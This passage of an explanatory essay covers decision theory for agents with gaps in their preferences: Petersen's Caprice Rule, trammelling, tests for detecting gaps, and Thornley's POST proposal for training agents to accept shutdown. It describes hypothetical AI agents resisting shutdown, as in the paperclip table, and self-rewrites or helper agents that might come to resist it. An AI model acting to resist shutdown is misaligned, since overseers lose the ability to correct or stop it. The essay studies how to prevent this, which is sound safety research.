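The Caprice Rule, however, also lets the agent choose among them at random. If it keeps A with probability ½ and otherwise stays at B, it has a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B. The second plan would have given it the same chance of B and replaced A with A plus, so by Stochastic Dominance the agent has a reason to control how it randomises. It could exclude that mixture and still have several others to choose from. Each of the others fits some complete ranking, much as Wentworth and Lorell would expect, but the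 agent's preferences don't determine which ranking that is.

### Trammelling

An agent with gaps in its preferences might keep those gaps but act more and more as if its preferences were complete, because repeated choice might shrink the set of options it is permitted to choose. Petersen calls this worry "trammelling".

He and Eric Chen argue that this doesn't happen when an agent knows its decision tree or has beliefs about how the tree may develop. Their argument is conceptual rather than a formal proof. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule was still free to choose the water. Similarly, an agent that carries out one of several acceptable plans hasn't acquired a preference for that plan over the others.

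Trammelling can occur when the agent discovers options it had never considered. Suppose it gives up A plus for B, expecting no further changes, and then unexpectedly gets the chance to become A. An extension of Petersen's rule forbids it to take something worse than an option it knew it could have had. It must therefore refuse A, which is worse than A plus, even though it has no preference between A and B.

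Petersen shows that this effect has a limit. If the tree grows but leads to no new outcomes, the agent's choices remain as open as before. If new outcomes appear, one can sort all the outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class but no two from different classes. The agent can then still choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. For instance, if A plus is the best design in its class and B plus is the best in another, no series of discoveries can force the agent to choose one over the other.

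The limit depends on the assumptions that the tree contains no chance events and that comparability is transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. Many ordinary gaps in preferences violate the second assumption. Kay can't rank a six-day beach holiday against a painting course, but she might prefer a sufficiently long and luxurious holiday to the course. She could then compare the better holiday with both the six-day holiday and the course, but still not compare those two with each other.

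In the discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the rule only moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For someone who wants an agent that never interferes with its off switch, it does not help that a different plan was permissible at the start.

Petersen answered that permissibility matters because it shows which options the agent doesn't mind choosing between. Such an agent has no reason to give anything up to make one of them more likely than another. He agreed that this isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and he hadn't yet worked out how his rule would interact with the further conditions Thornley imposes for that purpose.

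Another critic returned to the agent that starts with A and can get A plus by way of B. The agent has no preference between A and B, but if it looks ahead, it has to change from A to B. Petersen replied that the agent may still end with either A plus or B. The critic and Petersen are both right, because the rule requires the change to B but lets the agent either stay there or continue to A plus. A gap between two designs therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will never make an effort to move from one to the other.

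### Can an observer tell the difference?

The commenter who withdrew the argument for completing preferences also doubted that a single series of choices could distinguish a resolute agent with gaps in its preferences from an agent with complete ones. Thornley's counterexample is an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then declines to trade A for B plus. The Caprice Rule allows these choices, but they seem to conflict with complete preferences. The commenter replied that an agent that ranked A highest could make the same choices, since it need not take the shortest route to A.

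This answer is correct about a single series, but the difference shows when one considers everything an agent might do. Petersen describes an agent that first picks A or B plus, then picks A plus or B, and keeps both of the things it picked. It prefers A plus to A and B plus to B, and has no preference between anything of type A and anything of type B. His rule excludes A with B, because B plus with A plus is better, but it permits the other three combinations:

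- A with A plus
- B plus with A plus
- B plus with B

Each of these combinations fits some complete ranking. But no complete ranking permits all three if, as Petersen assumes, the value of one item doesn't depend on the other. Such a ranking would have to rate A equal to B plus, since the first two combinations differ only in having A or B plus. It would also have to rate A plus equal to B, since the last two differ only in having A plus or B. Then B plus would be better than B, B equal to A plus, A plus better than A, and A equal to B plus, which would make B plus better than itself.

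Small payments can also be used to test for gaps. An agent with gaps can refuse to pay either to make A more likely than B or to make B plus more likely than A. An agent that had complete preferences and was indifferent between A and B would prefer B plus to A, and would pay a small enough price to make B plus more likely. So the gaps may not show in the agent's choices in one history and still affect what it would do in others.

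### Gaps about shutdown

In a 2025 paper, Thornley proposes using such gaps to keep agents from resisting shutdown. He would train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

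Thornley uses "preference" for a pattern of behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. To produce gaps between lengths, developers can give an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. Thornley reports that this worked in simple reinforcement-learning agents. This result is evidence that training can create the gaps, but the claim that agents will keep them depends on his argument about resolute choice.

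The gaps in POST are unusually large, because no improvement, however great, makes the agent prefer a trajectory of one length to a trajectory of another. If the agent can also compare all trajectories of the same length, then two trajectories are comparable exactly when their lengths match. This makes comparability transitive, so Petersen's limit on trammelling applies better to this case than to Kay's.

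Thornley expects a capable agent to give some probability to every length, whichever option it chooses. He argues that, with further conditions, the agent will then choose X over Y whenever

$$\sum_i u_i(X_i) > \sum_i u_i(Y_i),$$

where $X_i$ is what the agent expects from X if its life has length $i$, and $u_i$ is its utility function for lives of that length. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in the formula.

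In one of his examples, an agent cares only about making paperclips:

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 90% |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 10% |

An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown, because resisting gives it 1.8 on average instead of 1.2. The POST-agent allows shutdown, because this gives it one more paperclip in either case and it ignores how likely each case is.

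Thornley says that a POST-agent's preferences are complete "in deployment". The gaps in its preferences are between options with no lengths in common, and on his account a capable agent never faces such a choice. If so, a money pump that depended on those gaps could not work, and the agent would have no reason to fill them in advance.

A POST-agent also has a reason not to rewrite itself into an agent that cares how long it runs. It doesn't use up resources just to shift probability between lengths of life, so it wouldn't make such a rewrite if that were the only effect. But it could accept a rewrite that made it better at producing paperclips, even if the rewrite might also make its successor resist shutdown.

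Thornley discusses a similar risk with new agents that a POST-agent builds to help it. He thinks a POST-agent would usually copy itself, since copying is easy and preserves its preferences. To build a capable agent with different preferences, it would probably have to set up a training process, and would then have its own problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants.
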